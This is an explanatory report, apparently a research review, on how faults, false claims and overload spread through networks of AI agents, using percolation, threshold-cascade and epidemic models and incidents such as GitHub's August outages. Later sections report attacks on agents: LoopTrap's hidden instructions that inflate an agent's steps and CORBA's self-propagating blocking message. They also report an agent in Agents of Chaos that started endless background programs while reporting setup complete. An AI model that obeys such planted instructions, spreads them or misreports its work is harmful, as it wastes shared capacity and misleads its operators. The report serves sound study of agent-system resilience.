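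Price and colleagues also looked for signs of preferential attachment by dividing the accounts into four equal groups according to when they first posted. Accounts in the earliest group received an average of 1,692 upvotes, compared with 1.9 in the latest group, and the medians were 21 and 1. Preferential attachment predicts an early advantage, but early accounts also had more days to collect votes and may have had more skilled operators or help from the platform. Price and colleagues therefore say only that the pattern is consistent with preferential attachment. The evidence is also indirect because upvotes are not links.

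### Who reads whom

Most links on Moltbook run one way. Li and colleagues found a reciprocity (the share of directed links that have a link back) of 13%. Price and colleagues found about 1%, but they counted only comments made directly on posts, which excludes the replies an author would usually answer with. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) counted replies to any content and found 20%. All three figures are below the 30% to 70% reported for some human social networks.

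These studies draw each link from the commenter to the author, but a fault could travel the other way, because an agent that comments on a post has probably had that post in its context. The agents with the most evidence of a wide readership are therefore those that receive comments from many others. In the network that Price and colleagues studied, the most any account had was 423 different commenters, about 3% of the agents. The largest number of agents that one account commented on was 3,473, but there is no evidence of how many of them read its comments. None of the twenty accounts that ranked highest for attracting comments was among the twenty that ranked highest for making them.

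This also complicates the use of betweenness. In the data of Li and colleagues, an account's betweenness correlates much more strongly with how many agents it comments on (0.88) than with how many comment on it (0.41). The apparent bridges are mostly prolific commenters, and comments that nobody reads don't connect agents. Some real connections are also missing from the data, because an agent that reads a post without answering leaves no trace.

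The timing of links matters as much as their direction. The median account in Price and colleagues' data made its first and last recorded actions 2.5 minutes apart. A map of all twelve days of activity therefore includes many agents that were never active at the same time, and overstates how connected they were at any moment. On a typical day from 4 February onwards, the network had about 3,700 agents, compared with 14,067 over the whole period.

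Some of the accounts may not have been agents. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report that verification was weak or absent, and Li and colleagues warn that people may have influenced much of the activity. Moltbook shows that a large, open population of mostly automated accounts can develop marked hubs within days, but it is poor evidence about agents that companies assign to a shared task.

It also doesn't supply an exponent for models of agent networks. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, for example, imposed a power law with an exponent of 2.5 on simulated agents and found that committed agents overturned a convention most easily when they occupied the hubs.

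### Hubs that designers build

An orchestrator is a hub because its developer puts it at the centre before the first message, so it does not have to attract links. It stays at the centre whether it has two workers or two hundred. A developer who looks only for an extreme degree distribution can overlook this kind of hub. In a star of one orchestrator and ten workers, the Gini coefficient of the degrees is only 0.41, about half the value for Moltbook. Yet every path between two workers runs through the orchestrator, so its betweenness is the highest possible, and all its links run both ways.

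Moltbook also has a hub by design, the platform itself, which does not appear in any of the comment networks. All posts and comments pass through it, so its failure would separate all the agents at once, however many links they had to each other. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the security company Wiz had found a flaw that exposed sensitive information from the platform's internal systems.

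The same reasoning applies to tool servers, agent frameworks and model providers. Two agents that never exchange a message may still depend on the same model provider, and an outage there would stop both. A map of who comments on whom does not show this dependence. *MoltReg*, one of the most influential accounts in Li and colleagues' ranking, offered other agents a common interface to tools, which suggests that services can also become hubs in an open network. But its rank reflects the comments it received. Measuring how far agents depend on a few services would require counting their calls to each one.

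The best indication of how common orchestrators are comes from Reid and colleagues' consultations with selected companies. The main deliberately built networks of agents in those consultations were coding tools, which use an orchestrator, so the star, or something close to it, is a common pattern among existing systems. Because the companies were selected, the consultations cannot show what share of all deployed systems have an orchestrator.

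## When does a fault in one node spread to most of the network?

Percolation theory models the loss of nodes, but the spread of a false claim between working nodes needs a different kind of model. Researchers use two main families of models, which differ in what they assume about a node with several faulty neighbours.

In a simple contagion, each contact with a faulty neighbour has the same independent chance of passing on the fault. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* defines a complex contagion as one in which infection depends on reaching a critical number of exposures. Suppose an agent has ten neighbours and three of them repeat a false figure. If each has a 20% chance of convincing the agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the agent instead accepts the figure once a quarter of its neighbours repeat it, the first two have no effect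 and the third always convinces it.

The seven sound neighbours have no influence in the simple contagion model, but in the threshold model they are why two faulty neighbours are not enough to spread the fault. Most of the disagreement about links comes from this difference.

### Nodes that one neighbour can tip

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gave each node a threshold φ between 0 and 1. A node fails permanently once at least a fraction φ of its neighbours have failed. The process begins with a seed of one failed node or a very small group of them, while all other nodes work, and runs until no more nodes fail.

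In a large, sparse random network, short loops are rare, so at the start each neighbour of the seed has exactly one failed neighbour. One out of k neighbours is a large enough share only if 1/k is at least φ, which means that

k ≤ 1/φ

Watts calls a node vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail, and stable otherwise. At a threshold of 0.25, nodes with up to four links are vulnerable. A node with five links is stable, because one failed neighbour is only 20% of its neighbours.

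A single fault can travel at first only through vulnerable nodes. To find out whether it keeps going, follow a link as in the Molloy-Reed argument. The link leads to a node of degree k with probability kp<sub>k</sub>/⟨k⟩. If that node is vulnerable, it fails and exposes its k − 1 other neighbours. The cascade grows if each exposure leads on average to more than one new exposure:

Σ k(k − 1) p<sub>k</sub> v<sub>k</sub> / ⟨k⟩ > 1

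Here v<sub>k</sub> is the share of nodes with degree k that are vulnerable. This inequality, Watts's cascade condition, is the one Callaway and colleagues used for attacks, with the chance of being vulnerable in place of the chance of survival. Removing every node with more than four links therefore gives the same sum as setting the threshold to 0.25. If the sum is above 1, a large part of the network stays connected after the attack, while in the threshold model one fault can bring down a large part of it.

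In a random network where every node has four links and fails once a quarter of its neighbours have failed (a threshold of 0.25), one failed neighbour is enough to make any node fail. Each failure exposes three more nodes, so one fault spreads through the whole connected network. If every node has five links and the same threshold, one fault does not spread.

That sharp contrast depends on identical thresholds. Suppose every node has five links, 30% of nodes have a threshold of 0.15 and the rest have 0.3. The average threshold is then 0.255, slightly higher than before. But the 30% are vulnerable, each exposure leads on average to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 new ones, and a single random fault brings down the whole network about 47% of the time. Watts found that more varied thresholds generally widen the range of networks in which one fault can spread.

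### The range of connectivity in which cascades occur

In an Erdős-Rényi network, where degrees vary around a mean, the cascade condition holds only between a lower and an upper limit on the mean degree. Below the lower limit, the network is too disconnected for a fault to spread far. Above the upper limit, too few nodes are vulnerable. For a threshold of 0.18, at which nodes with up to five links are vulnerable, the condition holds for mean degrees between about 1.0 and 5.8. For a threshold of 0.25, the range narrows to between 1.1 and 3.9. Above 0.25, the condition fails at every mean degree, so a single fault cannot start a global cascade, which is one that reaches a fixed share of the network however large the network is.

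At the sparse end of the range, Watts found cascades of all sizes, with frequencies that follow a power law. At the dense end, nearly every fault dies out after a few nodes, but the rare fault that does spread reaches almost every node. By his equations, about 70% of random single faults start a global cascade in a very large network with a threshold of 0.18 and a mean degree of 5. At a mean degree of 5.7, only about 11% do, but those still reach nearly the whole network.

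Large cascades can spread to most of the network because stable nodes withstand only one failed neighbour. Once a fault has spread through a large cluster of vulnerable nodes, many stable nodes have two or three failed neighbours and fail as well. Watts offers this as a plausible explanation but does not prove it.

In a test with 1,000 nodes and a mean degree of 6.14, one of 1,000 trials produced a global cascade. Watts points out that the fault that causes a cascade may look no different beforehand from the harmless ones. An operator of such a system could see hundreds of harmless faults and reasonably but mistakenly conclude that it was safe.

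The formula predicts no global cascades at a mean degree of 6.14, which is above the theoretical limit of 5.8. In *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, Whitney used simulations of 2,000 to 36,000 nodes to explain why they can still occur. Two vulnerable nodes fail and happen to share a stable neighbour that fails once two of its neighbours have failed. That neighbour then spreads the fault to a separate cluster of vulnerable nodes, where the same thing can happen again. In a network of 10,000 nodes, as few as two initial failures of this kind could bring down the whole network, although no cluster of vulnerable nodes had more than 21 members.

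This mechanism depends on short loops, which the derivation leaves out, and it becomes rarer as networks grow. The upper limit is therefore not a safe boundary for a network of a few thousand agents. Clustering makes it even less safe. The review *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) reports that global cascades occur more easily on clustered networks than on unclustered ones with the same degrees.

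### When several nodes are faulty at the start

Watts considered a seed of 0.1% of the nodes small enough to count as a single fault. Gleeson and Cahalane (2007) showed in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* that the conditions for a global cascade are very sensitive to seed size. According to the review *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), even a 0.1% seed dramatically shifts the limits of the cascade range.

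Their method treats the network as a tree and works upwards from the bottom. Let a be the share of nodes that are faulty at the start, and let q be the chance that a node has failed when the node above it is still sound. A node fails if it belongs to the seed, or if enough of the nodes below it have failed. In the network with five links per node and a threshold of 0.25, a node needs two failures among the four nodes below it, so

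q = a + (1 − a)(6q² − 8q³ + 3q⁴)

For a small seed, this equation has a solution with a small q, and the cascade stops there. That solution exists only while a is at most 13/256, or about 5.1%. Just below that point, about 14% of all nodes end up faulty, including the seed. Just above it, the only solution is q = 1, and every node fails. A network that a single fault could not harm therefore fails entirely when slightly more than one node in twenty starts out faulty.

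Simulations show the same kind of jump. *Threshold-limited spreading in social networks with multiple initiators* (2013) found that the critical share of initial faults depends on the threshold but not on the number of nodes. *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (2010) proves that this critical share exists in networks where a single node cannot start a global cascade. In networks with a dense core and a sparse periphery, the cascade can have two transitions, and *Core-periphery structure induces double phase transitions in information cascades* (2026) again found that a larger set of initial faults widens the range in which cascades become global.

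The final size of a cascade can still jump abruptly when every node is linked to every other. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) analyzes a population in which everyone responds to the overall share of active members and thresholds vary symmetrically around one half. The cascade stops at a quarter of the population when the seed is just below one ninth, but reaches everyone when the seed is just above one ninth.

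The number of initial faults matters in networks of AI agents because agents can fail at the same time. If many agents run the same language model and misread the same document, the network starts with many faulty nodes, and a calculation that assumes a single initial fault will greatly underestimate the risk of spread.

### Each exposure as a separate chance

The other family of models comes from the study of disease. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) describes two standard versions. In the susceptible-infected-recovered model, recovery brings immunity, so an outbreak always ends. In the susceptible-infected-susceptible model, a recovered individual can catch the disease again, so the infection can persist.

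Xie and colleagues use a model of the second type for agents. In each round, an agent that holds a false claim drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. Each faulty neighbour whose output it reads has a separate chance β, the adoption probability, of making a sound agent take up the claim. If s<sub>i</sub>(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

s<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = (1 − δ)s<sub>i</sub>(t) + (1 − s<sub>i</sub>(t)) [1 − Π<sub>j</sub>(1 − βa<sub>ij</sub>s<sub>j</sub>(t))]

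The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The product is the chance that no neighbour convinces it, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one does.

Early on, all the probabilities are small. The factor 1 − s<sub>i</sub> is then close to 1, and the bracket is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. Written for all agents at once, with I as the identity matrix, the equation becomes

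s(t+1) = ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

Some patterns of probabilities keep their shape from one round to the next and only grow or shrink. These are the eigenvectors of A, and a pattern with eigenvalue λ changes by a factor of 1 − δ + βλ per round. The fastest-growing pattern belongs to the largest eigenvalue, the spectral radius ρ(A). The fault therefore grows at first if 1 − δ + βρ(A) is greater than 1, or

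βρ(A) > δ

Suppose ten agents have two-way links, an adoption probability of 0.2 and a correction rate of 0.5. In a mesh, each agent has nine neighbours, so ρ(A) is 9. In a star, the orchestrator can pass the fault to nine workers in one round and receive it back from all nine in the next. The number of routes the fault can take therefore grows ninefold every two rounds, so ρ(A) is √9 = 3. In a chain, ρ(A) is 2cos(π/11), or about 1.92.

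| Layout of ten agents | ρ(A) | βρ(A), compared with δ = 0.5 | Growth per round | Average share of agents holding the fault in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 9 | 1.8 | × 2.3 | 57% |
| Star | 3 | 0.6 | × 1.1 | 9% |
| Chain | 1.92 | 0.38 | × 0.88 | 0% |

The fault spreads in the mesh and the star and dies out in the chain. A fault that grows at first may still not reach most of the network. In the star, it settles at an average of less than one agent in ten, as shown in the last column, which gives the steady state of the full equation. In a real team, chance would soon end an outbreak with so few carriers, but the equation tracks only averages, so in the model the outbreak never ends.

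The fault can also die out by chance in the first round. A single faulty agent in the mesh has a 7% chance of dropping the claim before any other agent adopts it (0.5 × 0.8⁹), and a faulty worker in the star has a 40% chance (0.5 × 0.8).

The condition can mislead in the other direction when links run one way. In a pipeline where no output returns to an earlier agent, the spectral radius ρ(A) is 0, so the condition never holds. A false claim can still pass from the first agent to the last, because the spectral radius measures whether a fault can sustain itself by circulating, and a fault can reach the last agent without circulating.

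The correction rate, δ, matters as much as the links. Xie and colleagues fitted δ for four layouts and got values between 0 and 0.025. At values this low, almost any two-way network meets the condition. Whether agents adopt claims at a constant rate per exposure is a separate empirical question.

### The vanishing epidemic threshold

Under this condition, a fault spreads through a given network once β/δ exceeds a minimum, the epidemic threshold. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2000) found that this minimum disappears in large scale-free networks.

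Their argument groups nodes by degree. Write λ for β/δ, and Θ for the chance that a randomly followed link leads to an infected node. While infections are rare, a node with k links is infected with probability of about λkΘ. But Θ must also equal the average of λkΘ over the nodes that links lead to, whose average degree is κ:

Θ = λΘ ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = λκΘ

An infection can sustain itself if its infectiousness, λ, is above the epidemic threshold of 1/κ. The ratio κ also sets the threshold for random losses. In networks whose degrees follow a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, κ grows without limit as the network grows, so the infectiousness a fault needs to sustain itself approaches zero.

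Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tested this on networks grown by preferential attachment, with three links per new node and up to 8.5 million nodes. They infected half the nodes and let the process settle. They found no threshold, but weak infections persisted at very low levels. Their formula for the share of infected nodes is about 2e<sup>−1/(3λ)</sup>, where λ is the spreading rate. This gives 7% for a λ of 0.1 and 0.25% for a λ of 0.05.

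They proposed this to explain a puzzle about computer viruses. In records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, strains survived for many months (the typical lifetime was about 14 months for two of the three types), even though protection was usually available within days or weeks. Yet most of them infected only a tiny share of computers. A model with an ordinary threshold can produce this pattern only if the infectiousness of every virus happens to lie just above the threshold, while the scale-free model produces it over a wide range of infectiousness. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because they inferred the shape of the network on which the viruses spread from that of the Internet instead of observing it.

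The threshold reaches zero only in an infinite network. In the earlier example of a million nodes with an exponent of 2.5, κ is about 100 and the threshold is about 1%. A low threshold means that a weak infection can persist, but not that it will spread to most nodes.

### What one more link does

The threshold and simple contagion families give opposite answers about how many links a designer should give each node in a large random network where all nodes have the same number. Suppose φ is 0.25 under the threshold rule and δ is 0.5 under simple contagion. In this network, ρ(A) equals the number of links per node.

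| Links per node | Failed neighbours needed to tip a node | Random initial faults needed to bring down the whole network | Smallest β at which a simple contagion spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | one node | 0.167 |
| 4 | 1 | one node | 0.125 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.1% of nodes | 0.100 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.3% of nodes | 0.063 |
| 9 | 3 | 6.5% of nodes | 0.056 |

In the contagion model, each additional link makes spreading easier. In the threshold model, more links can stop a cascade, but their effect is not steady. The fifth link per node protects the network because one faulty neighbour is no longer enough to make a node fail. The sixth, seventh and eighth links weaken that protection because two failed neighbours are still enough, and each node has more neighbours that might fail. The ninth link raises the requirement to three. Over a longer range, adding links tends to protect the network. In a very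 large network where every node is linked to every other, 25% of the nodes must start out faulty for a cascade to occur.

The same reversal occurs in small teams. In the mesh of ten agents, with a threshold of 0.25, three agents must be faulty before the fault spreads to the others, but in the chain any single faulty agent causes all the rest to fail, one after another. Under simple contagion, the mesh is more vulnerable than the chain.

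Adding links makes contagion easier only if the new links do not weaken the existing ones. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) compare two assumptions in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. If every link carries a fixed amount of exposure, the growth factor is proportional to ρ(A). If each sender instead divides a fixed total exposure among its receivers, the condition for early growth is the same for every layout in which all agents send to someone. For the ten agents, a total of 0.6 per sender and a correction rate of 0.5 would let a fault grow in both the chain and the mesh.

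Their experiment with six agents running grok-4.3 matched the first assumption. As the number of neighbours rose from 2 to 4 and then 5, the share of exposed neighbours that adopted a false claim stayed at one third. A faulty agent therefore misled an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others in the first step. In a subset of 12 tasks where the claims could travel further, the share of other agents that ended up adopting them was 20% with two neighbours and 33% with four or five. The experiment used one model and a fixed protocol, so it is weak evidence about agents that choose whom to write to or that skim long messages. A drawback of cutting links is that each agent has fewer independent answers to compare.

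### Hubs as obstacles and as starting points

Hubs have opposite effects on the two kinds of spread. We can compare the earlier network of a million nodes, 990,000 with 2 links and 10,000 hubs with 202, to a Poisson network with the same mean degree of 4. At a threshold of 0.2, nodes with up to five links are vulnerable.

| | Network with hubs | Poisson network |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold model: new exposures per exposure (a cascade needs more than 1) | 0.495 | 1.73 |
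| Simple contagion: smallest β/δ at which a fault spreads | 1% | 20% |

One fault can start a global cascade in the Poisson network but not in the network with hubs. A hub fails only after 41 of its neighbours have failed, so the hubs stop the fault from spreading between short chains of ordinary nodes. The figure of 0.495 is the same as for the network after an attacker had removed all its hubs, because a hub that does not fail blocks the fault as completely as a missing hub would. In a simple contagion, the hubs instead help the fault spread by lowering the epidemic threshold twentyfold.

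Under simple contagion, hubs are also the nodes most likely to have the fault. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's model with λ = 0.1, a node with three links is infected about 4% of the time and a node with 100 links about 55% of the time.

Hubs resist threshold cascades when each node fails only after a certain share of its neighbours has failed. If a fixed number of failed neighbours is enough, hubs fail most easily. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* describes this as the weakness that Watts's share-based rule was meant to correct. Watts argued that a share is natural for decisions, since each signal matters less to someone who receives many. That assumption suits an orchestrator less well if it accepts any worker's report without comparing it with the others.

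Hubs are strong starting points for faults in both families. Under the threshold rule, in the network with hubs, a fault starting at an ordinary node tips about two others and one starting at a hub tips about 200, but neither becomes global. To bring down the whole network, an attacker would need about 72,000 faulty nodes chosen at random, but only about 1,300 if all were hubs, according to Gleeson and Cahalane's method adapted to seeds chosen by degree. *Threshold-limited spreading in social networks with multiple initiators* also found that choosing the starting nodes by degree worked better than the two other methods it tested.

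Watts derived that a single starting node with k links sets off a global cascade with probability 1 − (1 − c)<sup>k</sup>, where c is the probability that a link leads into the large cluster of vulnerable nodes. In the Poisson network with a threshold of 0.18 and a mean degree of 5.7, c is about 2%. A fault at a node with six links has a 12% chance of starting a global cascade, and a fault at a single added hub with 100 links would have an 88% chance. In networks without such hubs, Watts found that most cascades near the dense end of the range start at nodes of average degree, because there are so many of them.

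Dividing a network into modules can limit the spread of a fault, wherever it starts. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020) found that a cascade needs fewer initial faults when they occur at the best-connected nodes. But the cascade spread from one module to another only if the links between them reached a minimum density, and that minimum was the same however the starting nodes were chosen.

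In a star of one orchestrator and nine workers, a fault does the most harm at the orchestrator under both models. With a threshold of 0.25, it takes three faulty workers to tip the orchestrator, but a faulty orchestrator tips all nine workers at once because it is each worker's only neighbour. In the first round of the simple contagion with a β of 0.2, a faulty orchestrator misleads 1.8 workers on average, while a faulty worker misleads the orchestrator with probability 0.2.

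Both calculations give every source the same influence. *Cascading Behavior of an Extended Watts Model on Networks* (Nishioka and Hasegawa, 2021) gives the initially faulty nodes more influence by lowering the thresholds of their direct neighbors, which makes global cascades easier to start. Similarly, a worker that gives an orchestrator's instructions more weight than a colleague's message would have a lower threshold for faults that start at the orchestrator.

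## How does overload at one node bring down others?

Overload can bring down a node that has received only legitimate work, because the node takes on the load of others that have stopped. In the contagion models, by contrast, a node fails because it picks up something wrong from a neighbour.

### Load and capacity

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), turned this into a model by assuming that every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic at each time step, along the shortest path between them. A node's load L is the number of shortest paths that run through it, which is its betweenness. Because capacity costs money, they made each node's capacity C proportional to its load in the intact network:

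C = (1 + α)L

The tolerance α is the node's spare capacity. At α = 0.2, every node can carry 20% more than its usual load.

The cascade begins with the removal of one node. Traffic that passed through it takes other routes, which changes the load on the remaining nodes. Every node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails permanently, and the traffic shifts again, until no remaining node is over capacity. Motter and Lai measured the damage by comparing the size of the largest connected component before and after the cascade.

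| Network | First node removed | Tolerance α | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free, about 5,000 nodes, mean degree 2.0 | Random | All values tested | Largest component keeps nearly its full size on average |
| Same | Highest load | 0.2 | More than 60% of nodes fail or are cut off |
| Same | Highest load or degree | 1 | Largest component shrinks by more than 20% |
| Scale-free, 5,000 nodes, mean degree 3.1 | A key node | 0.05 | Less than 10% of the largest component remains |
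| 5,000 nodes with exactly 3 links each | Any | 0.05 | No cascade |
| Internet map, 6,474 nodes | Highest load or degree | Up to 0.4 | More than 20% of nodes can be cut off |
| Power grid of the western United States, 4,941 nodes | Highest load | 1 | Less than half of the largest component remains |

Percolation theory would predict almost no damage from the loss of one node in 5,000. The scale-free network that Albert and colleagues studied broke up under attack only after losing about 18% of its nodes. In the overload model, removing one node can be enough to break up a network, even if every other node has twice the capacity it normally needs.

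Random removals do little harm because most nodes lie on few shortest paths, so their loss shifts little traffic. In the network where every node has three links, no node carries enough traffic for its loss to overload the others. Nodes in the power grid have fairly similar numbers of links but carry very different loads. Removing the most heavily loaded nodes caused a global cascade, but removing those with the most links did not.

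The results for random failures are averages, which can hide rare large cascades. On the Internet map, Motter and Lai tested 50 random nodes and 5 chosen ones as the first to fail. The chance that any of the 50 was also one of the 5 is about 4%.

Load also does not reliably predict which node is the most dangerous to lose. *Predicting the cascading dynamics in complex networks* (2022) applied the model to a test power grid of 118 nodes and found two nodes with similar loads whose removal caused cascades of very different sizes. In a version where links fail instead of nodes, *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) found that the overloaded links could be far from the first broken one. An operator who checks only the neighbours of a failed component could therefore miss the next failure.

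### One orchestrator takes over from another

Suppose orchestrators A and B each direct five workers, and every worker sends its orchestrator one report a minute. Each orchestrator then has a load of five reports a minute and, with a tolerance of 0.4, can handle seven.

1. Orchestrator A crashes, leaving its five workers without instructions.
2. Recovery software assigns those workers to B, whose load rises from five reports a minute to ten.
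3. B is over its capacity of seven and fails.
4. All ten workers are idle, although none of them has a fault.

The takeover was meant to save A's half of the work, but it also stopped B from doing its own half. If the software had left A's workers idle, B would have kept doing half the work. If B could reject work it cannot handle, the system would still process seven out of ten reports.

B can absorb the whole load only with a tolerance of at least 1, which leaves at least half its capacity unused in normal operation. When one of n equal orchestrators fails, the load on each of the others rises by a fraction 1/(n − 1), so the tolerance must be at least 0.5 with three orchestrators, 0.25 with five and 0.1 with eleven.

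Motter and Lai measure load by betweenness, the number of shortest paths through a node, which would make this takeover look much safer. If the two orchestrators are linked, 40 shortest paths run through B before the crash and 45 afterwards, an increase of only 12.5%. The increase is small because betweenness also counts traffic between the two teams, which B would already be carrying. In the example, B's load doubles because workers report only to their own orchestrator.

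The model also treats failure as all or nothing. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on running large services reliably, describes a more gradual collapse. In its example, a group of servers is handling 1,000 requests a second when another group fails, raising the load on the first to 1,200. The servers run out of resources and complete well under 1,000 requests a second. An overloaded agent may likewise keep working but lose track of earlier instructions, as Reid and colleagues described.

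### How retries multiply the load

Software often repeats a call that has failed. This helps if the failure was a brief accident, but adds load if the cause was overload. In an example from Google, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which the callers send again a second later along with the next 10,100. The server now receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, then 300 a second later. An excess of 1% can keep growing until the server crashes and its requests move to other servers.

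The effect multiplies when several layers retry independently. In an example from Google, code in the user's browser calls a frontend, which calls a backend, which calls a database. If the browser code, frontend and backend each make up to four attempts, one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. In general, n layers with r retries each can produce (r + 1)<sup>n</sup> attempts.

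That is the worst case, when every attempt fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the average number of attempts per click is

(1 − p<sup>64</sup>) / (1 − p)

This comes to 2 attempts if half fail, 10 if 90% fail and 47 if 99% fail. Retries therefore add little load to a healthy database but a lot to one close to collapse.

A team of agents can have the same three layers. The software that connects a worker to a tool may retry a failed call, the worker's model may respond to the error by calling the tool again, and the orchestrator may assign the failed task to another worker. Ordinary software limits retries at the first layer, but the other two depend partly on what the models decide. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) assumes that the limits on retries and repeated steps in deployed agents may be missing, disabled or ineffective, and searches source code for the endless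 loops that could result. It does not measure the load these loops would cause.

Overload can also persist after its cause has gone. In another of Google's examples, a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the traffic to 9,000 does not help, because restarted servers immediately receive more requests than they can handle. If only 10% of the servers are healthy, traffic must fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

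A component that is merely slow can do similar damage. Google describes servers that can have 1,000 requests in progress at once. They receive 1,000 requests a second and finish each in a tenth of a second, so they normally have about 100 in progress. If 5% of requests never finish and the servers wait 100 seconds before giving up, those requests alone would need room for 5,000. The servers then fail about 80% of all requests instead of 5%. An orchestrator that can manage only a limited number of tasks at once is in a similar position if it waits a long time for a stuck worker.

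### Outages under growing load from AI agents

Google's numbers are illustrations, but a series of accidental outages at GitHub, a platform where developers store code and run automated jobs, provides measurements. GitHub (2026) says in its availability report for August that a routine update on 6 August briefly reduced capacity at one site. Traffic shifted to the remaining sites and pushed them past their limits, much as in the example of the two orchestrators. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. A bug slowed the recovery by giving machines jobs that were no longer valid, which they kept retrying instead of doing real work.

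On 17 August, GitHub's traffic reached a new peak and a component that handles network traffic for other software failed to scale up. Several load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, ran out of capacity, and logins failed across many services. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, points out that two separate kinds of retry made this worse. Retries inside GitHub's systems overloaded the load balancers, while a bug in the code editor VS Code made it send far too many requests to a login service for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. Requests to that service rose roughly tenfold, from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. GitHub could not fix the editor on every user's computer during the outage, so its engineers blocked the requests and then gradually let them back in.

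AI agents contributed to the growth in traffic, but it is unclear how much. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* reports that monthly commits (saved changes to code) rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained* quotes GitHub's technology chief as saying in April that workflows using agents had "accelerated sharply". GitHub has not said what share of the peak on 17 August came from agents, and the components that failed were conventional servers. The outages are therefore good evidence of how overload spreads through services that agents use, but not of how it spreads between agents.

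In a third overload, on 26 August, a burst of events pushed a database past its limit. GitHub had no automatic circuit breaker, a control that cuts off calls to an overloaded component, so its engineers had to slow the incoming work by hand.

### Agents that loop or fill up a server

Most evidence of overload among agents comes from researchers who provoked it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. At one point, two agents were replying to each other in a loop while a person prompted them every few messages. The loop seemed accidental, and the agents' owner shut one of them down.

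The team then tried to create a loop on purpose, in four ways:

- One agent had to watch its files until nothing changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
- The same agent had to watch a file that its own checks modified. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
- Two agents had to compare notes on their projects. One mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the conversation after about six minutes.
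- Two agents had to answer each other's messages and add a question each time. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

The last result amounts to fewer than 300 tokens an hour, which is far too little to overload anything. The two endless background programs could be a more serious problem, because an agent can start many such programs and each takes up capacity until someone notices it. In a separate test, a researcher emailed files of about 10 MB to agents that had agreed to remember all their conversations with her. After about ten emails, the mail server stopped working. Shapira and colleagues do not report whether this disrupted other agents.

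An attacker can also make an agent do more work than its task needs. *LoopTrap* (2026) tested hidden instructions designed to convince an agent that its task was unfinished. Across eight agents, the attack multiplied the number of steps by 3.57 on average and by 25 at most. If ten workers normally make equal use of a shared service and the attack affects one of them, multiplying its steps by 3.57 raises the total load by 26%, and multiplying them by 25 raises it to 3.4 times the normal level. This assumes calls to the service grow in proportion to steps, which the test did not measure.

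### Agents that block each other

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, tested an attack that combines overload with spread. The attacker instructs one agent to keep repeating a message and to pass the same instruction to its neighbours. An agent counts as blocked if it produces only that message from then on. A blocked agent uses computing power without doing any work.

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on agent teams built with the AutoGen and Camel frameworks, using GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran ten trials per setting, each starting the attack at a random agent. When all agents could read each other's messages, the attack blocked between 30% and 92% of a team of ten, depending on the framework and model. They also compared five layouts, with a simpler command to repeat an action 100 times as the baseline.

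| Layout | Agents blocked | Agents blocked by the simpler command | Turns until the attack reached its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 92–98% | 72–82% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Cycle | 85–98% | 47–57% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Chain | 78–88% | 43–45% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 37–52% | 4.9–7.6 |
| Random | 67–75% | 32–57% | 5.8–6.3 |

The ranges cover the four models. The attack was fastest in the star, probably because the central agent can pass the message to all the others at once. It was sometimes weaker than the simpler command. In an AutoGen team of five agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo, it blocked 22% of the agents and the simpler command blocked 74%. All four models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

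*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes the attack as able to spread whatever the layout. It did spread in all five, but the layout clearly affected its speed and reach. The survey also describes a simpler way to block a team, in which an attacker slows down the manager that assigns the tasks. If the other agents wait for the manager before continuing, the whole team stops. The survey gives no measurements of how often or for how long this happens. Anthropic's research system had a similar weakness in reverse, because its lead agent waited for its subagents.

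Measurements from agent systems in everyday use are scarcer still. The closest example in GitHub's report is an incident on 20 August involving Copilot's cloud agent, which works on coding tasks on GitHub's servers. A regional outage slowed the database that stores its tasks' status and results. The programs that write to the database could not keep up, and a backlog grew for hours. At least 54 organisations saw delayed results, but the agents finished their tasks and no work was lost. The overload spread from the database to the programs that depended on it, but not to the agents. GitHub's figures cover delays in status updates but not the load or capacity of any agent, so they cannot be used to estimate a tolerance α for the system.

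## Which team layout copes best with one faulty ordinary member?

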